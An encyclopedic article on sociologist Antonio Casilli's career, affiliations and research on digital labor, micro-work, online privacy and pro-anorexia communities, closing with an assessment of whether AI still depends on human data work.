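# Antonio Casilli, sociologist of digital labor: career, books and research

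## Who is Antonio Casilli, and what posts has he held?

Antonio A. Casilli (born in Italy on 18 February 1972) is a sociologist and full professor at Télécom Paris, the telecommunications engineering school of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He studies the human work inside digital services and artificial intelligence. He writes about people who label images so that software can learn to recognize them, people who correct the software's mistakes, and ordinary users whose posts and clicks become raw material. His best-known book, *En attendant les robots* (2019), appeared in English in 2025 as *Waiting for Robots*. In it he argues, very roughly, that automation hides human work more often than it eliminates it.

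According to *Who I am*, the biography on his website, Casilli co-wrote two documentary films based on his research, *Invisibles* (2020) and *In the Belly of AI* (2025), and has done fieldwork in Africa, Europe, Asia and Latin America. His employer, Télécom Paris, describes him as a longtime regular commentator on the public radio station France Culture. He founded the research program DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor) with the sociologist Paola Tubaro and co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL).

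### The basic terms

*Digital labor*, as Casilli uses the phrase, is any activity on digital platforms, paid or unpaid, that produces value for their owners. An Uber driver performs digital labor, and so does someone who rates a restaurant or uploads a holiday video. The word "digital" is also a pun on the Latin for finger. A review in the French online magazine La Vie des idées (2019) quotes him describing digital labor as the work of the finger that counts, but also "points, clicks, presses the button".

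That definition is deliberately broad. In *En attendant les robots. Enquête sur le travail du clic*, a long review of the 2019 book, Besson (2021) quotes Casilli describing a continuum that runs from unpaid activity through underpaid activity to work with flexible pay. Besson, a management scholar at the University of Lille, finds the line between working on demand and working as a social media user far from clear. He also notes that the book's estimates of how many people do digital labor range from 40 million to several hundred million worldwide. These workers are hard to count because many have no contract and wouldn't describe themselves as working. Casilli and another sociologist, Dominique Cardon, had already written a book in 2015 about whether the concept is useful at all.

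Casilli considers clicks a form of labor but doesn't think users should be paid a wage for them. In an interview with Giacomini (2020) for the Italian Fondazione Bassetti, he called that idea completely wrong and suggested a tax on data extraction instead, modeled on pollution taxes. Companies that had to pay for each country's data would have a reason to collect less of it.

*Micro-work* consists of short, standardized online tasks that pay by the piece, often a few cents each. A typical task is to draw a box around every pedestrian in a photograph or transcribe a few seconds of speech. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the classic marketplace for such tasks. The Green European Journal's *Antonio Casilli*, an author page from 2018, describes micro-work as hard to measure, with small tasks and "even tinier amounts of pay".

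*Data work* covers all the human work that produces, labels or checks the data behind AI systems. Micro-work is one form of it. An outsourcing company's employee who labels images also does data work, but isn't a micro-worker, because the company pays a salary and organizes the job.

A *platform* is a digital service that connects users, workers and clients and sets the terms on which they deal with each other. Casilli told Giacomini that platforms extend beyond the traditional firm to become part company, part market, and that they depend on extracting value from their users more than on producing it themselves. In the passages that Besson quotes, this value takes three forms. Users sort information by rating and commenting, which keeps the service usable. The platform earns cash by taking commissions or reselling data. It also uses what people have uploaded to train AI systems, in the hope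 of future growth.

### From Italy to Paris

Casilli trained as a political economist before he became a sociologist. He wrote in *Intro* (Casilli, 2014), a message to iDC, a mailing list for people who study digital media, that he had done so "in my previous life". He probably trained at Bocconi University in Milan, though neither his own biography nor his employer's biography of him names a university or a first degree.

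His early writing fits that background. The *Publications* list on his website includes a 1999 chapter with Yuri Biondi that combines a universal citizen income with monetary reform, and a 2001 entry on "cooperation" for an Italian lexicon of post-Fordism (the economy that followed mass factory production). By 2001 he had also published two books in Italian.

It is unclear exactly when Casilli moved to France, because his own account is inconsistent. In the 2014 message he wrote that his Italian life stopped in 2000, "when Berlusconi was elected for the second time", and that he then left for "a life of poverty and freedom". But Silvio Berlusconi won his second general election in May 2001, so Casilli either left in 2000 and attached the wrong event to it, or left after the election and misremembered the year. The message is jokey throughout, so it is not a reliable source for exact dates.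 The journalist Gambaro (2012), writing in *La Repubblica*, noted only that he had moved several years before. Casilli's first French journal article, written with Corinne Boujot about animals in the imagery of virtual worlds, dates from 2002, which fits either version.

Casilli earned his doctorate in Paris at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school of the social sciences. He completed his thesis in 2006 under Georges Vigarello, a historian of the body. He wrote about how people imagined the human body between 1984 and 2001 in cyberculture, the mix of fiction, theory and enthusiasm that grew up around personal computers. He drew on material from Europe, Japan and the United States.

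The thesis traces how one utopia, the body regenerated by technology, changed over time. In the 1980s, when home computers were spreading, the dominant figure was the cyborg. Casilli read it as a body infected by the machine, and he tied its appeal to the fear of contamination during the AIDS epidemic. In the early 1990s, people hoped instead to leave the body behind and live in virtual realities where nothing could infect them. When the Web arrived, attention moved to the body that users put together online.

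He concluded that the anxieties of cyberculture centered on one particular idea of the body, the one that biomedicine endorsed. AIDS had badly shaken public confidence in biomedicine, which gave rival ideas of the body room to grow. He kept returning to this material, including in "A History of Virulence", a 2010 article in *Body & Society* on the body and computer culture in the 1980s.

### Research fellow, associate professor, full professor

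Casilli's earliest academic post on record is at the Centre Edgar-Morin, a research center that EHESS ran with the CNRS, France's national research organization. Casilli (2010) listed it as his only affiliation in a November 2010 article in the journal *Réalités industrielles*. The center was later renamed LACI, within a larger anthropology institute called IIAC, so "LACI-IIAC" in his later biographies refers to the same place.

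He then became associate professor (*maître de conférences*) at Télécom ParisTech, as Télécom Paris was then called. It is unclear when he started. His 2010 signature suggests that he had not yet joined, although academics with two jobs sometimes sign with only one. An undated biography from Les Laboratoires d'Aubervilliers, an arts center just outside Paris, describes him as associate professor of digital humanities and coordinator of two projects: Anamia, on web communities around eating disorders, and another on social media in the British and Greek riots. The British riots took place in August 2011, and the Anamia team delivered its final report in 2013, so he had most likely joined the school by 2013, perhaps a year or two earlier. The first firmly dated evidence is the 2014 mailing-list message, which he signed as associate professor at Télécom ParisTech and researcher at the Centre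 Edgar-Morin, so he was still affiliated with EHESS.

Casilli next sought the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), a French qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral students. Candidates submit a substantial body of research to a jury, and full professors normally need the qualification. Casilli announced on his blog that he would defend his habilitation at Université Paris Dauphine on 5 October 2018. According to Besson, the habilitation thesis became the basis of *En attendant les robots*, which explains how such a large book could follow within three months. When the book went on sale on 3 January 2019, Casilli signed a short message to an Italian mailing list, *Novità editoriale* (Casilli, 2019), as "Associate Professor (HDR)".

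He was promoted to full professor within the next two years or slightly less, but the exact date is unclear. Giacomini introduced him as *professore ordinario*, the Italian term for full professor, for the interview of 13 November 2020.

Casilli holds one job, but because French academic affiliations overlap, biographies variously call him a professor at Télécom Paris, a professor at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and a researcher at "i3 CNRS". Télécom Paris is a *grande école*, a selective school outside the ordinary university system. Casilli told the mailing list that it dates from 1878 and prides itself on having invented the word "telecommunication". In 2019 it joined four other engineering schools to form the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and it dropped "Tech" from its name around the same time. Casilli works in the school's department of economics and social sciences, on a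 team that studies digital technologies, organization and society.

Casilli's laboratory is the Interdisciplinary Institute on Innovation (i3), a joint research unit. In such units, which are very common in France, the CNRS shares a lab with one or more schools, and employees of either can belong to it. Membership connects Casilli to the CNRS but does not make him a CNRS employee.

### The seminar on digital cultures

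For many years Casilli also ran a seminar at EHESS, *Étudier les cultures du numérique* ("Studying digital cultures"), which outside listeners could attend for free. He used it to try out his arguments and invited people whose work he wanted to discuss.

Télécom Paris and Giacomini both date the seminar from 2007, but Canal-U's *Casilli, Antonio A*, a profile on a French academic video site from his years as associate professor, gives 2009. The seminar's change of title doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it came later. On 25 November 2010 Casilli opened the year under the earlier title, "Body and information and communication technologies", with a session on viruses that drew directly on his doctoral interests. The new title was in use by 20 November 2012, when he gave a session disputing the idea that privacy is ending. More biographies give 2007, but several of them share the same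 sentences, so they aren't independent confirmation. 2007 is the better guess because his employer uses it.

The guests at Casilli's seminar reflect how his interests developed. Juan Carlos De Martin, co-founder of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society in Turin, spoke at the last session of 2017–18 about universities in the age of algorithms. Casilli became a fellow of the center the same year. On 17 June 2021 the guest was Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego. The announcement, *Séminaire ecnEHESS Lilly Irani éthique et démocratie des infrastructures numériques* (Casilli, 2021), describes her as one of the first researchers to study micro-work and a co-founder of Turkopticon, a collective formed around Mechanical Turk workers. At Irani's invitation, Casilli had signed an open letter in May 2018 asking Google not to turn its technology into weapons.

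The session with Irani, a webinar held with the Paris arts venue La Gaîté Lyrique, was the last of the 2020–21 academic year. There is no record of a later one. Casilli's current biography on his website doesn't mention the seminar, which suggests that it has stopped, although he doesn't seem to have announced its end.

### Affiliations as of December 2026

Casilli holds a post at Télécom Paris and is a member of i3. He has also had a number of looser affiliations, mostly unpaid or temporary, and his biographies are not up to date on all of them.

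Casilli is an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies the networked society. Its online profile of him, *Antonio A. Casilli*, places him in the research group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics. His role there is to build links between the institute and DiPLab, and he also collaborates on a project called ENCORE. The institute does not give a starting date.

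Casilli became a faculty fellow of the Nexa Center, part of the Polytechnic University of Turin, in 2018, and he still signed as one in January 2019. The Nexa Center's profile *Antonio Casilli* now lists him as a member of its board of trustees. The profile includes a documentary from 2020, so it dates from that year or later. Biographies that mention only the fellowship are out of date.

In *Exciting News*, a post on his website, Casilli (2024) reported that Churchill College, Cambridge, had elected him a French Government By-Fellow, in effect a visiting member of the college, in February 2024. He planned to stay until the end of that year, working mainly as a visiting researcher at the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and using the Cambridge libraries for a new book on the history of human computation. He also scheduled an October seminar on how much labor it takes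 to make a labor-saving technology and a November workshop on the harm AI does to people and the environment.

Casilli seems to have remained affiliated with the Minderoo Centre after his visit. He lists himself as an associate researcher there, and *Antonio Casilli*, a profile in his institute's magazine, Polytechnique Insights, also gives him that title. The profile includes a 2025 film, so its text dates from after his visit was due to end.

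Casilli's fellowship at Churchill College has probably ended. The college's page, *Professor Antonio Casilli*, still lists him as a by-fellow from 2024. But *Antonio A. Casilli*, a biography from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes worker-owned and user-owned platforms, calls him a "former by-fellow". The consortium's wording fits best with the plan he announced in 2024, and a college can easily leave a visitor's page online after the visit ends. Still, the college has not published an end date, so his formal status is unsettled. His own website says the college elected him an "overseas fellow", but "by-fellow" is the safer title because the college itself uses it.

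Télécom Paris still describes Casilli as an associate fellow of LACI-IIAC at EHESS. So does the Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF), which funded a project of his in 2020–21. Its page, *Professor Antonio Casilli*, has a note that the details are correct as of 29 April 2026. But the page is weak evidence that he still holds the position, because its wording matches the Télécom Paris biography almost exactly, including a typo. The newest book in the Télécom Paris version is the 2020 Italian translation of *En attendant les robots*, so the text looks about six years old despite the 2026 date. Casilli's more recent account of himself lists the Berlin and Cambridge positions but not EHESS. He may well have let the association lapse, but neither he nor the school has said so.

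## What did he study before he turned to the labor behind AI?

Before he wrote about data workers, Casilli mostly studied how people present themselves, make friends and quarrel online. He had already published two books in Italian. *La fabbrica libertina* (1997), about the Marquis de Sade and the industrial system, was part of his first research, which examined how industrial technology shaped the way people imagine the body. *Stop mobbing* (2000) is about bullying at work, which Italians call "mobbing", and particularly about violence through communication.

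### Les liaisons numériques

In *Les liaisons numériques* (2010), Casilli asked whether the web had produced a new kind of social life. He argued against the common beliefs that the online world is immaterial, that the body disappears there, and that the web isolates people. According to Goyet's review (2011), the book has one part for each belief, on spaces, bodies and ties.

Casilli begins with the computer's move into the home, where what had been a "technological totem", a symbol of overwhelming intelligence, became a household tool with a desktop that its owner could arrange and decorate. People who post from home live in what he calls a double habitat, because their posts have both private and public value. He puts gifts at the center of this social economy. People contribute to online communities for free because they want recognition, like to feel important and can see their contributions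 published immediately, though he would later call much of this activity labor.

The part about the body grew out of his doctoral research. While preparing the book, he analyzed 654 English-language press articles about hacking from 1985 to 1988 (Casilli, 2009, *Le stéthoscope et la souris*). Journalists had described hackers in military terms, as people who attacked and invaded computers. Around 1988, at the height of the AIDS alarm, they switched to the vocabulary of disease, and software companies sold antivirus programs with names like Data Physician and Flushot. Meanwhile, AIDS activists were using computer networks to share treatment information and campaign for looser rules on drug trials. Casilli thought computer enthusiasts were worried about the body, whereas some commentators thought they wanted to forget it.

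Casilli also studied traces of the body on the web. According to Goyet, he sorts them into one-dimensional traces such as names and email addresses, two-dimensional traces such as stories and photographs, and three-dimensional avatars. Drawing on field studies of dating sites and the virtual world Second Life, he describes a "palimpsest body" that users keep rewriting in dialogue with their offline body.

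In discussing isolation, Casilli used the distinction between *bonding*, which strengthens ties inside a group, and *bridging*, which links groups through weaker ties. He compared online chat to apes grooming each other, which keeps the group together. In a related article from November 2010, he concluded that the internet was pulling society closer together, not breaking it up. But in a blog post about a Pew survey, he suggested that heavy users of social media quarrel because they feel close and expect intimacy, which leads them to drop ordinary politeness and take any distance as a slight.

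Goyet found the book useful for dismantling myths about the internet and for reworking classic sociological concepts. But he thought Casilli often neglected mediation, the part that the medium itself plays in what people do with it. As a result, Casilli sometimes presents the internet as a liberating force that satisfies a general desire for company, and he replaces the myth of the missing body with the myth of an enabling technology. His later work is much less open to this objection because he closely examines the companies that run the platforms.

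### Censorship and the 2011 riots

During the British riots of August 2011, politicians including Prime Minister David Cameron blamed social media, and officials met Facebook, Twitter and the makers of BlackBerry Messenger to discuss tighter rules. Casilli and Tubaro responded with a project called ICCU (Internet Censorship and Civil Unrest). On 11 August, Casilli announced in *Is a social media-fuelled uprising the worst case scenario?* (2011) that they aimed to show that censoring social media during unrest makes things worse for everybody. Because this aim already assumed a conclusion, their method deserves a close look.

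*Social Media Censorship in Times of Political Unrest* (Casilli and Tubaro, 2012) adapts Joshua Epstein's 2002 model of civil violence. It is an agent-based model, a program in which simple software agents interact on a grid according to set rules. Casilli and Tubaro's version has 1,120 citizens and 64 police officers. Every citizen has some level of grievance. An aggrieved citizen turns violent if it detects no police nearby, or if enough other protesters are active to offset the police it detects. The police arrest active citizens at random and jail them for up to 30 time steps.

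Casilli and Tubaro represented censorship through each agent's *vision*, the distance it can see. A vision of 10 means no censorship and 0 means total censorship. They also changed the original model's rule that citizens move to random places within view. In their version, citizens head for the place with the most active protesters around it, like rioters using BlackBerry Messenger to find where the rioting is.

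They ran the model for 1,000 time steps at each level of vision. Under total censorship, violence rose to its maximum and stayed there. At most levels of partial censorship it dropped but never quite stopped. Without censorship there were sharp outbursts, but the society was completely calm 32.5% of the time. That figure fell to 10.2% at a vision of 9 and 0.3% at 8, and it was zero at every lower level.

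Without censorship, average violence was only slightly lower than with moderate censorship, and its peaks were higher. Casilli and Tubaro argued that the stability of moderate censorship, which might be a reason to prefer it, came from locking people up, since the jailed population was largest at a vision of 7. They also tested a government that cut vision by one point whenever protest passed a threshold. When that threshold was 15% of citizens or lower, the government ended up with total censorship and a permanent riot.

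Casilli and Tubaro list no separate vision setting for the police, and police officers in the model they started from also move within a range of vision. If the same setting governs the police in their version, "censorship" limits what the police can see as well as what the rioters can see, which real censorship of Twitter wouldn't do. That might partly explain why a riot never ends at zero vision, and why the number of jailed agents at first grows as vision improves.

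Casilli and Tubaro acknowledged other limits. The British government never censored the networks, so their scenarios are hypothetical, and a time step doesn't correspond to any real period. They also cited a 2009 simulation by Garlick and Chli, who found that restricting communication calms rebellious societies but stirs unrest in peaceful ones. Casilli and Tubaro replied that nobody can reliably measure how rebellious a society is, so leaving communication open is wiser. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but their simulation shows only that censorship could prolong unrest under certain rules, and it isn't evidence about what happened in London.

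### Eating disorders and the "pro-ana" websites

Unlike ICCU, the ANAMIA project, which began in January 2010 with Casilli as scientific coordinator, had data from the people concerned. The researchers studied websites by and for people with eating disorders, often called "pro-ana" (pro-anorexia) because critics accuse them of promoting the illness. According to the University of Greenwich's *Awareness raising of the benefits of online social networks*, 284 users of French- and English-language sites completed an online survey in 2011–12, and 37 gave in-depth interviews. The survey covered respondents' personal networks online and face to face.

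The "pro-ana" label fit badly. In the Institut Mines-Télécom press release *Eating disorders* (2013), Casilli reported that fewer than 20% of users had anorexia alone, while 45% had mixed disorders and 28% had bulimia. Half of the users had a normal body mass index, so they weighed too much to be treated for anorexia. They also generally did not refuse care. The University of Greenwich reports that more than half of those with a disorder were in treatment, usually with several professionals and for three or four years. They often found the care insufficient.

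The network data help explain what users got from the sites. *“Pro” ana?* (Tubaro, 2014) describes people with eating disorders as needing support but not wanting everyone around them to watch what they eat. Many therefore kept their contacts on these sites separate from family, school and Facebook. For everyday problems such as hair loss, they mostly wanted information, which a distant acquaintance on a forum could supply. Serious problems such as hospitalization also called for empathy and practical help.

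Casilli thought that banning the sites would backfire. In a blog post quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to ‘Self-Harm Blogs’ After Tumblr Banned Them?*, he described a "toothpaste tube effect". Legal pressure had squeezed blogs from the middle of the network to its edges, where they formed dense clusters that outsiders could hardly enter. Doctors and charities would then find it harder to reach the people inside. According to the University of Greenwich, the number of sites stayed roughly stable despite repeated threats of restrictions.

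This became a political question in April 2015, when the French government proposed a year in prison and a €10,000 fine for promoting extreme thinness online. Casilli and Tubaro published an op-ed in the newspaper *Libération*, launched an appeal with a federation of 25 charities and presented their findings to a Senate committee. Parliament dropped the clause. In a submission to Britain's national research assessment, the University of Greenwich, where Tubaro worked at the time, credits the project with preventing the law. The assessment rewards universities for such effects, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But the submission also quotes the member of parliament Gérard Sebaoun citing ANAMIA at the bill's final reading, so the research clearly played a part.

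Casilli and Tubaro published *Le phénomène « pro-ana »*, a book on online pro-anorexia communities, with Presses des Mines in 2016. According to the publisher's press release, they attribute much of the phenomenon to gaps in the health system. Many users lived in "medical deserts", areas with few doctors, and were looking for daily support that hospitals didn't provide. Casilli and Tubaro wanted more care instead of prison sentences, and suggested that health professionals provide some of it online.

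The American association NEDA did not accept this picture of the sites, warning that they endanger people with eating disorders and vulnerable people who don't have one. Casilli replied, in IMT's release, that certain associations and makers of parental control software had conducted "unscrupulous surveys". That doesn't really address NEDA's concern. ANAMIA surveyed people who were already using the sites, so its results can't show how many vulnerable visitors became ill, or whether users would have recovered faster without them. The case against jailing the sites' authors is stronger than the case that the sites do more good than harm, because it depends only on most of those authors being ill themselves and easier to help in the open.

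### Privacy as negotiation

*Against the Hypothesis of the End of Privacy* (2014) disputed the claim, common around 2010, that privacy was over. Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, for example, had presented a change in the site's terms as an adjustment to new social norms. Tubaro, Casilli and Sarabi argued that the usual idea of privacy was too simple to describe what users were doing.

That idea goes back to an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who defended an individual's right "to be left alone". In this view, each person has a core of sensitive information, and outsiders violate privacy by gaining access to it. Tubaro and colleagues proposed treating privacy as a negotiation instead. A new user discloses a little, watches how others react and adjusts. The user may give up privacy on one point to gain friends or to keep it on another. No piece of information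 is inherently private or public, because that depends on the exchange with other people.

Companies also take part in the negotiation. Casilli counted ten revisions to Facebook's terms between 2006 and 2013 that affected personal data, as cited in *Why Online Privacy Is Not Dead* (Tubaro, 2014). In eight cases, protests forced the company to back down and apologize.

To explore how such conflicts develop, Tubaro and colleagues simulated a small social network with 50 agents. Each agent has a profile that is either open to everyone or visible only to its contacts, plus three numbers representing its cultural tastes. At each step an agent may add or drop a contact. If it does, it moves its tastes toward those of its contacts and reviews its privacy setting. An isolated agent opens its profile after failing ten times to make a contact, while an agent with too many contacts closes its profile.

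When agents preferred bonding, they split into small, like-minded groups, and average privacy ended slightly below its starting point. When they strongly preferred bridging and were also open to different tastes, they all joined one large network, and privacy dipped at first and then rose steeply. The researchers then had the network's operator force every profile open whenever a majority had been closed for 500 steps. Agents closed their profiles again, the operator reopened them, and the cycle repeated. In another version, where agents closed their profiles if too many of their contacts knew each other, these interventions left average privacy higher than it would have been without them.

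The researchers wrote the rule that popular agents close their profiles, so it is not very surprising that a highly connected network ends up with many closed profiles. In the main version, privacy also rose above its starting level only at the strongest preference for bridging that they examined in detail. The cycles are more interesting because they resemble Facebook's repeated retreats, though that resemblance does not test the model.

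Tubaro and colleagues acknowledged that they used no empirical data, largely because the companies kept it to themselves, and left it to others to check the model against reality. Their simulation can show that the end of privacy is not inevitable under plausible assumptions, but not how many real users behave like the agents or which settings best describe Facebook. The agents also notice every change at once and know how to reverse it, which is hard for someone facing a page of legal small print. For that reason, the researchers use the book to ask regulators to stay vigilant instead of trusting users to protect themselves.

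### Trolling as work

Casilli wrote about trolling, the practice of provoking people online, in a 2012 essay on Britain's Defamation Bill. By 2014 he was connecting it with labor. In a message to the iDC mailing list that September, he outlined a conference paper that built on work with two students, Sylvain Abel and Estelle Auboin. They treated trolling as a social process from which companies can make money, and rejected the idea that trolls are simply a certain type of person.

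Casilli gave three examples: advertisers imitate internet memes, companies and political campaigns run fake grassroots movements (astroturfing), and software and game makers get crowds of users to test unfinished products. Technology companies call for censorship of trolls while profiting from similar behavior. He called this activity "troll labor" and saw it as continuous with digital labor in general.

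The outline has no figures, so it is hard to know how much money was involved. It also uses the word "trolling" loosely, since someone who tests an unfinished game isn't necessarily provoking anybody. But Casilli had changed the question he asked about online behavior. In 2010 he had described contributions to online communities as a kind of gift, and now he was asking who profits from what people do there. He took up that question at length the next year, in his book with Dominique Cardon.

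## What does he argue in Waiting for Robots, and how well has it held up?

In their 2015 book *Qu'est-ce que le digital labor ?* ("What is digital labor?"), Casilli and Cardon gave different answers to the title question. In *New Book 'Qu'est-ce Que Le Digital Labor?'*, Casilli (2015) told fellow internet researchers that it was the first book in French on the subject. He spent the next few years developing his side of the argument into a theory of automation.

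### The debate with Dominique Cardon

In *Digital Labor*, his chapter of the book, Casilli (2015) presented the subject as a return to his Italian years, when he wrote an economics thesis at Bocconi University. (He also wrote in the chapter that he left Italy for good in 2001, which makes that year more likely than 2000.) He gave three reasons for treating everyday online activity as labor: it produces value that the platform's owners keep, the terms of use govern it as a contract, and the platform measures it through likes, follower counts and reputation scores. Posting a holiday photo on Facebook meets all three conditions.

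The activity doesn't have to take skill or even attention. Casilli's best example is reCAPTCHA, the Google test that asked people to prove they were human by typing out distorted words. Their answers helped Google digitize books. Mechanical Turk pays people for the same kind of task. Casilli therefore says that if a service is free, you work there, revising the old saying that you are the product.

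Cardon thought this description ignored how users see their own activity. They post because they enjoy it, want to express themselves or like other people's company, and nobody orders them to. In *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, Lamoureux (2025) describes the dispute as being about whether the activity is coerced or disinterested. Cardon also doubted that users create most of the value. In another 2015 text, quoted in Vercellone's *Les plateformes de la gratuité marchande* (2020), he wrote that data gain meaning and value when algorithms aggregate, filter and rank them. A single like is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with billions of others.

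The two were closer than this makes them sound. Casilli listed a later article by Cardon in Nexa's *Un numero speciale sul digital labor* under the title "Digital labor: exploitation without alienation". Casilli's chapter discusses a similar idea from the Israeli researcher Eran Fisher, who argued that social media combine a lot of exploitation with little alienation. Exploitation here means that the owners take value that others produce. Alienation is low because people use these platforms to keep up with their friends, which doesn't feel like assembly-line work.

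Vercellone, an economist at Université Paris 8, defends the labor view. He argues that an algorithm is a machine, the product of past work, and produces nothing until users supply it with data. Other critics compare user data to oil, a raw material that companies extract. Vercellone replies that oil is a fixed stock, whereas data flow only as long as people keep clicking. His reply shows that companies need users, but it doesn't show that the users are working, since rain also gives weather forecasters a constant flow of data without being labor.

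Casilli has a better answer to the objection that users don't think of themselves as working. For a long time society didn't recognize housework as work, and often neither did the women who did it. Someone searching Google for a recipe acts on purpose, even if they don't have Google's profits in mind. This makes Casilli's usage defensible, though not compulsory. Whether clicking counts as labor depends a good deal on whether we are asking who profits from it or who needs the protection of labor law.

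### From jobs to clicks

Casilli opens *En attendant les robots* (2019) with an intern at a company that advertises an artificial intelligence to its clients. As Besson retells it, the intern soon finds that people in Madagascar do most of the work by hand. The rest of the book explains how such arrangements arise.

The process starts when a company splits a job into small, standardized tasks. Casilli calls this *tâcheronnisation*, from *tâcheron*, a worker paid by the task, and the English edition uses "taskification". Companies also organize the activity so that it leaves usable data behind, which is called "datafication". Casilli compares both to the way early 20th-century managers broke factory work into timed movements. He sees them as more refined ways to control workers, not as major technical advances.

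A platform then passes the tasks to whoever will do them cheaply or for nothing. Sometimes the work goes through several layers of people. A skilled freelancer may win a complex contract online, split it into micro-tasks for a crowd of badly paid workers and reassemble the results for the client. Companies can also shift tasks onto customers. Martin Gibert's review in La Vie des idées, *Cannibal Machine*, discusses Casilli's example of the cash machine, where customers do part of what a teller used to do.

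Finally, the company presents the result as automation. Amazon was unusually open about the human labor involved, naming Mechanical Turk after an 18th-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. In *From the virtual class to the click workers* (2020), Casilli recalls a 2006 speech in which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described the service as, roughly, "humans as a service". Mechanical Turk workers have to pass a CAPTCHA-type test every 45 minutes because clients want to be sure the workers haven't handed the job to software.

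Casilli thinks companies have two motives for the pretense. He told the Belgian association PAC in 2019 that the promise of automation is a stick for disciplining workers and a carrot for attracting investors. Workers who expect a robot to replace them will ask for less, and investors will pay more for a company that seems to need hardly any staff.

### Three kinds of platform

Casilli sorts platforms by the work people do on them. *On-demand services* such as Uber sell work that someone does in a particular place. The driver earns a fare and also produces data. The phone's location signal improves the mapping software, and the driver's ratings and earnings feed the algorithm that sets prices.

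*Micro-work* platforms such as Mechanical Turk sell piecework to clients, often companies that are training AI systems.

*Social media* such as Facebook rely on what Casilli calls networked social labor, which is mostly unpaid. To show that it is labor, he points to click farms, which pay people to like and share things. Facebook itself charges a few dollars to "boost" a post. Casilli argues that if a click is work when a click farm pays for it, the same click is also work when a user does it for free. He makes the same comparison between paid moderators, who remove violent posts, and users who report them.

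The comparison isn't enough by itself. A kickabout in the park is not work just because professional footballers make the same movements for a living. Casilli also needs the point that a company makes money from the users' game, which takes him back to his 2015 argument. The amount is very uncertain. According to Besson, the book cites estimates of the value of a like that range from $0.0005 to $174.

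### Editions and reviews

Casilli's website lists a French pocket edition of the book and Italian, Spanish and Arabic translations. The Italian title is blunter, *Schiavi del clic* ("Slaves of the click"). Sofritti (2021), in *Schiavi del clic*, noted that Casilli wrote the book before the pandemic made platforms far more pervasive. The University of Chicago Press published the updated English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, translated by Saskia Brown, in January 2025. Its subtitle is *The Hired Hands of Automation*, although Casilli (2025) announced it on his blog as "The Hidden Hands".

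Lamoureux's review focuses on the new material in that edition. In a reworked introduction, Casilli compares AI to a used car that needs constant maintenance. He also argues that generative AI, which produces text or images, hasn't ended micro-work. Workers still train the models before release and verify their output afterward, for example to help the models handle foreign languages and regional accents. Some workers impersonate the machine, watching shop cameras for thieves while the client believes software is doing it. Casilli adds that user posts have become training material for language models, so unpaid activity feeds the new systems too.

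In his updated proposals, he wants the law to recognize digital labor as work, with the usual social protection and union rights, and he supports worker-owned cooperative platforms. Because the work moves so easily across borders, he welcomed the EU's 2024 law on human rights in supply chains.

Reviewers generally liked the book. Perez, an economist at Université Paris 1, praised its thesis as original and contrary to dominant ideas. Pallez (2019), in *Le digital labor*, called the investigation detailed and fascinating, though she belongs to i3, Casilli's research unit. According to Casilli in *Top Journal Science Reviews My New Book*, a review of the English edition in *Science* called it "essential reading". MIT Technology Review also recommended it.

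Besson admired Casilli's erudition but found the book exhausting. It repeats its themes, has no chapter summaries or index, and lacks a synthesis of its many examples. Piling up examples, he wrote, amounts to neither proof nor a general concept. Gibert thought Casilli overlooked how much users get from free services, and he considered their data a fair exchange. That is a reasonable objection to the word "exploitation", but it doesn't refute the claim that users work, since people can also work for payment in kind.

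### Does AI depend on human data work?

Gibert asked in 2020 what would become of Casilli's model if machines learned to do without labeled data. To a large extent, they have. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT are first trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of unlabeled text. People wrote most of that text, so Casilli can still say that the models depend on human activity. But the book is striking because it describes a dependence on hidden micro-workers, which is very different from a dependence on text that people have put online.

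The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the need for human examples further in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that practiced on problems whose answers a program could check, without human-written demonstrations of how to reason. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed several languages. For the finished model, DeepSeek had human annotators tidy up some of the training examples.

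Some of the paid work has moved to more skilled people. *Business Insider* reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators, mostly generalists, and planned to expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold. A month later, *TechCrunch* reported that Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI, had more than 30,000 experts, who earned an average of over $85 an hour.

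These rates support the claim that AI depends on human data work, because companies wouldn't pay them for work they could easily skip. But they fit badly with the rest of Casilli's account. In 2015 he defined digital labor as a contribution of "low intensity" and "low expertise", and in 2019 he described platforms that send tasks to cheap, interchangeable people. A lawyer who marks a model's legal reasoning is neither cheap nor interchangeable. His surveys with Tubaro document that poorly paid data work still exists, but his account no longer describes the whole trade well.

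AI still depends on people, but it relies less on their labels for tasks where a computer can check the answer, and more on experts for other tasks.

### Does automation move work or abolish it?

Casilli gives convincing examples of work that moved rather than disappeared. In the English edition he adds Twitter, where Musk cut the staff from 7,500 to about 1,000 after buying the company in 2022 and left much of the fact-checking to users. But someone else could collect examples of work that did disappear, so the examples alone don't show which happens more often.

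Casilli supported this with productivity figures. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should rise sharply, but the US statistics he cited from 2017 showed average gains below 1%. That argument has held up well so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

The evidence from individual tasks points the other way. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers the AI agents that OpenAI's own researchers use. In October, these agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did this work themselves, without hidden workers in Madagascar. Some work does shift to the researchers, who have to choose the tasks, write instructions,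 check the results and deal with failures. But unless checking a task takes as long as doing it, a successful run leaves less human work than before.

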